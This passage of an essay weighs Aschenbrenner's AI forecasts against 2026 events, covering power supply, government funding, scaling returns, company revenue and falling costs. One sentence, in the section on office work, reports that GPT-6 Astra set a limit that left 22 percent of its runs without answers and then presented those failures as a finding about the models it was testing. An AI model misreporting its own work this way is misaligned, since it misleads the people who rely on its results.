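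He forecast that AI as a whole would use power equal to 5 percent of American electricity output in 2026, or about 24 gigawatts. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of "tens of gigawatts" is consistent with that, but it is too loose to be a close check.

He was also right that companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), which checks the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026, lists more than 250 gigawatts of planned gas capacity across the country, as well as ten gas plants for Hyperion and a five-gigawatt project in West Texas that involves Microsoft and Chevron. But the wait for large turbines had reached six years, so a company that ordered one at the end of 2026 might not receive it until 2032. The two years that Aschenbrenner allowed for building a plant now look far too short.

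### Government money or company money

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to pay for much of the AI buildout, as it did for the atomic bomb. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI companies will merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort and Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than outright nationalisation. He argues mainly on security grounds that startups could not keep their work from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control what would amount to a decisive weapon.

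He used the bomb's early history as his model for how this would happen. Officials were slow to fund the research and ignored a British report for months. The government moved quickly once most of the scientists believed a bomb could be built. He expected the same to happen with AI after a few more startling advances.

But most technologies that armies depend on never had a Manhattan Project. Electricity, steel and computing go into every modern weapon, and governments mostly buy them from private firms and keep only the last steps secret, such as the plans of a particular bomber. If AI turns out to be a similar general input, a government can protect its military uses without owning the data centers. A defender of Aschenbrenner can reply that the giant clusters needed for advanced AI are expensive and hard to copy, as isotope separation was for the bomb. That is a good reason for a government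 to guard the clusters, but it doesn't show that Congress has to pay for them.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates what such a government programme might achieve. Like The New Atlantis, it compares AI with the Manhattan Project by share of GDP and does not mention Bohr's joke. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme to about $244 billion.

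Berg and Ho imagine the government pooling the country's AI chips and spending at the rate of the Apollo program for three years. By the end of 2027, it could train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. That would be about two years ahead of the existing trend, and pooling the chips alone would gain about a year. A single site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and the gas plants that companies already planned to open in 2027 would supply enough power. They assume ample money and political support, so they are estimating what a determined government could do.

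Dubach found that by May 2026 no merger had taken place and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025, used the language of the Manhattan Project but did not adopt its structure. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not quite passed.

Four companies now plan to spend $740 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. That is three times the Apollo-sized budget imagined for a national project and six times the Manhattan-sized one. A national project would now help more by putting the chips in one place than by adding money. Epoch AI expects the largest site that companies complete in 2027 to have about 1.5 gigawatts of power, a fifth of what Berg and Ho thought a government could assemble by then.

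## What the comparison with the bomb does not show about AI

The Americans dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design. Their physicists were confident it would explode if Oak Ridge separated enough uranium-235. A company that builds a ten-gigawatt data center knows how much computing power it will get, but not what the AI models it trains there will be able to do. So the Manhattan Project is evidence that a country can afford a huge technical effort, but not that a huge AI effort will reach its goal.

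### What more computing power buys

The physicists' confidence came from calculation. Frisch and Peierls estimated the size and effect of a bomb on paper, before anyone had separated more than a trace of uranium-235. Their estimate of the critical mass and the MAUD Committee's estimate of the cost were both far too low, but few of the physicists involved doubted that enough uranium would explode.

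AI developers also have a rough formula. In January 2020, a team at OpenAI reported that language models get steadily better at predicting the next word as developers increase computing power, data and model size. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie 2026) quotes Sam Altman's summary that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement, so returns diminish. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would have 10,000 times the computing power of the one used to train GPT-4, or four tenfold increases. How much these increases would matter depends on what better predictions enable a model to do, which the formula does not cover.

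Progress on a particular task can evidently be very fast even when returns diminish along a logarithmic curve. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as Latent Space reported. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

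Progress on ordinary office work is slower. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task.

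That result is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, on the grounds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If Epoch AI removes tasks once a model masters them, the remaining ones will always look hard. Still, an employer has to check and repair work that meets 65 percent of the requirements, which limits what anyone will pay for it.

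### Computing power or better methods

The gains in mathematics are evidence for spending only if the spending produced them. Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences among leading models to the computing power used in training. Method matters much more among smaller models, and some developers get the same result with 1/61 of the computing power that others need. Mertens measured performance with a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, so the percentages may not hold for other abilities.

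Other results suggest that methods matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149, respectively, for general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success.

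But better methods often need a lot of computing power to make a large difference. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold of that at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to methods whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor when they trained both to a modest standard and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data make up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct. Their own models were tiny, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations.

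Finding better methods also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI's help accounts for less than half of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research after accounting for the extra computing power available for experiments. An earlier estimate put AI's share at 80 percent.

Computing power seems to have been necessary for most of the progress at the frontier of AI, but not sufficient. A company that bought the chips but kept the methods of 2012 would have wasted most of its money. The relationship was simpler at Oak Ridge, where twice as many working separation units produced about twice as much enriched uranium.

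### A programme that failed

People cite the Manhattan Project because it worked. In 1946, the US Army Air Forces began a programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Engineers ran jet engines on a reactor's heat on the ground in Idaho, and a bomber carried a small reactor on test flights, although the reactor did not propel it. No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. One difficulty was the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew from radiation, and by the end of the 1950s long-range missiles could do much of a bomber's job.

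President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961. He told Congress that it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. That was more than half the cost of the bomb, before adjusting for inflation.

Like the bomb, the nuclear-powered aircraft was based on sound physics and paid for by the same government, and its engineers had working reactors. Anyone who argued in 1946 that the bomb had shown what money and determination could do would have expected the aircraft to fly. Bohr's joke can lead people to reason the same way about AI.

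A defender of the AI buildout can reply that AI developers have tested their approach at every size, while the aircraft's backers never had a flying version to improve. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Toronto, trained the winning entry in an image-recognition contest on two graphics chips in his bedroom. MacKenzie cites an estimate that the computing power behind leading models has since grown four- to fivefold a year, and the models have kept improving.

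This is a good reply, and it makes the comparison with the bomb almost redundant, because fourteen years of results from AI are better evidence about AI than one success in 1945 or one failure in 1961. But those results come only from sizes that developers have tried, and the case for spending trillions is about sizes that nobody has tried.

### Companies need a return

Companies have to earn back what they spend on data centers, or find investors who believe they will, whereas the US government never had to make money from the bomb. In late 2025, the economist Servaas Storm argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the companies won't earn back their spending and that the buildout is a bubble.

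Storm's case starts with the cost of running the models. The price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. But a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to around 22,000, because newer models reason at length before they answer. On those figures, a query costs about twice as much as before. Cheap Chinese models also limit what American companies can charge. DeepSeek's R1, for example, cost $0.14 per million tokens, compared with $7.50 for OpenAI's o1.

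He also thinks the companies are borrowing against assets that lose value quickly. Large technology companies borrowed $75 billion for AI in September and October 2025, compared with an average of $32 billion a year over the previous decade. The equipment lasts three to five years and loses 20 to 30 percent of its value annually. If the four largest spenders put roughly $565 billion into AI in 2026, all of it into such equipment, that equipment would lose $113 billion to $170 billion in value a year. The true loss is smaller because some of the money goes to buildings, which last longer, but the companies must also pay for electricity and staff.

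One of Storm's revenue figures is wrong by a factor of ten. He writes that 5 percent of ChatGPT's users pay for it, or about 4 million people, but 5 percent of the 800 million weekly users he cites is 40 million. At $20 a month, 40 million subscribers would bring in nearly $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion. OpenAI said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, about ten times the figure for early 2024. That growth is close to the curve Aschenbrenner called naive, though the total is small compared with the spending.

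Those who expect the returns think the demand is real and lasting. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told investors in November 2025 that computing was moving permanently to his company's kind of chip, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, would need many more of these chips. Storm replies that the orders come from the small circle of companies betting on AI, some of which Nvidia finances. The asset manager BlackRock argued that today's technology companies are financially much sounder than those of the dot-com boom. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because four of the five biggest spenders have since begun to spend more than their operations bring in.

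Storm's technical argument has held up less well. He wrote that scaling was "hitting a wall" and that language models could not reason. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The disagreement is now about whether such abilities will earn enough money soon enough. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, where a better answer is worth a lot of money. If they are right, AI does not have to transform the whole economy to pay for the data centers. But the best model scored only 12 percent on their test of work in those fields, so the revenue they expect depends largely on abilities that models still lack.

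Investors can build a great deal during a bubble before it bursts. British railway investment in the 1840s, which Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent for spending at this rate, ended in a crash that ruined many shareholders, but it left the country with a railway network. AI chips would have less lasting value because they become obsolete within a few years. A crash could also stop the buildout long before it reached a trillion-dollar cluster. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in 2025 that a government loan guarantee might be necessary, which would have moved some of the risk to taxpayers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said he opposed bailing out individual companies.

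### A less certain kind of project

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 prices and thought that AI might attract as much worldwide over several decades. Their point about money is out of date, because four companies together now spend more than ten times that amount on AI in one year. The other differences they describe are still relevant to whether a crash programme for AI would succeed.

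They argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded because physicists had done the difficult science before it began in 1942, while nobody understands the principles of intelligence. This somewhat understates what the project's scientists still had to discover, but the contrast with AI is fair. Even if AI today is closer to the physics of 1939, when Bohr spoke, than to that of 1942, most of their point stands, because a government that had ordered Oak Ridge built in 1939 would have been gambling.

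AI models have improved greatly since 2019, even though developers have no theory of intelligence and researchers still cannot explain in any detail how the models reason. Progress therefore does not require a theory, but it is harder to forecast without one, and an investor in a trillion-dollar cluster needs a forecast.

Martin and Halina also point out that everyone at the first bomb test in July 1945 knew that the project had succeeded, whereas there is no agreed test for AGI. Events in 2026 support their point. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Latent Space reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. Two months later, Epoch AI found that newer models still could not do its employees' work. A company can prosper without settling whether it has built AGI, since customers pay for useful tools whatever they are called, but a government that asked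 Congress for trillions to reach AGI would find it harder to say when it was finished.

The Manhattan Project also brought together most of the relevant experts. Many had fled Europe in the 1930s, and the war made it possible for them to work in isolated laboratories under strict secrecy. AI researchers work for competing companies, which keep results from one another and repeat one another's experiments. This probably slows AI down more than it limits what is achievable. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would gain about a year, which gives a rough idea of the delay but does not count the benefit of pooling people.

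Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with the bomb. Private companies built the grid piecemeal, and governments regulated it later. The grid is also a precedent for very large investment, but its builders could stop at any point and still have something to sell.

### Falling costs

Much of the Manhattan Project's cost came from haste. When a problem had several possible solutions, the project's leaders often funded all of them at once so that one failure would not delay the bomb. After the war, other countries built their own bombs for much less. The claim that something "would take a whole country" can therefore stop being true from one decade to the next, even if no country makes that effort.

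*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which a model could reach a given score on five benchmarks. That price fell about thirteenfold a year, four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing ever fell. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for about 0.04 cents. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a given level, perhaps because its developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The drop in prices may also overstate the drop in costs if companies sell at a loss.

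Those prices are for using a model, not training one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls four- to eightfold a year, with error ranges from no fall to tenfold. If it fell fivefold a year and chip prices stayed the same, a model that required a trillion-dollar cluster today would require a $1.6 billion cluster in four years. If it fell twofold a year, the cluster would still cost more than $60 billion.

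Falling costs weaken Bohr's kind of doubt, because an objection based on today's cost may later stop applying. They also weaken the case for a crash programme. If an ability will be affordable in a few years anyway, a government that pays a hundred times as much to have it now gains only those few years.

However, if every company waited for prices to fall, prices would probably fall more slowly. The cheaper methods come partly from the companies that spend the most, because researchers need chips to find them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements bring little or no benefit in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. A single country can wait more safely if others keep spending and it doesn't mind if they get there first.

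In 1942 the Americans feared that Germany would build a bomb before them. As Martin and Halina point out, the German project was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended.
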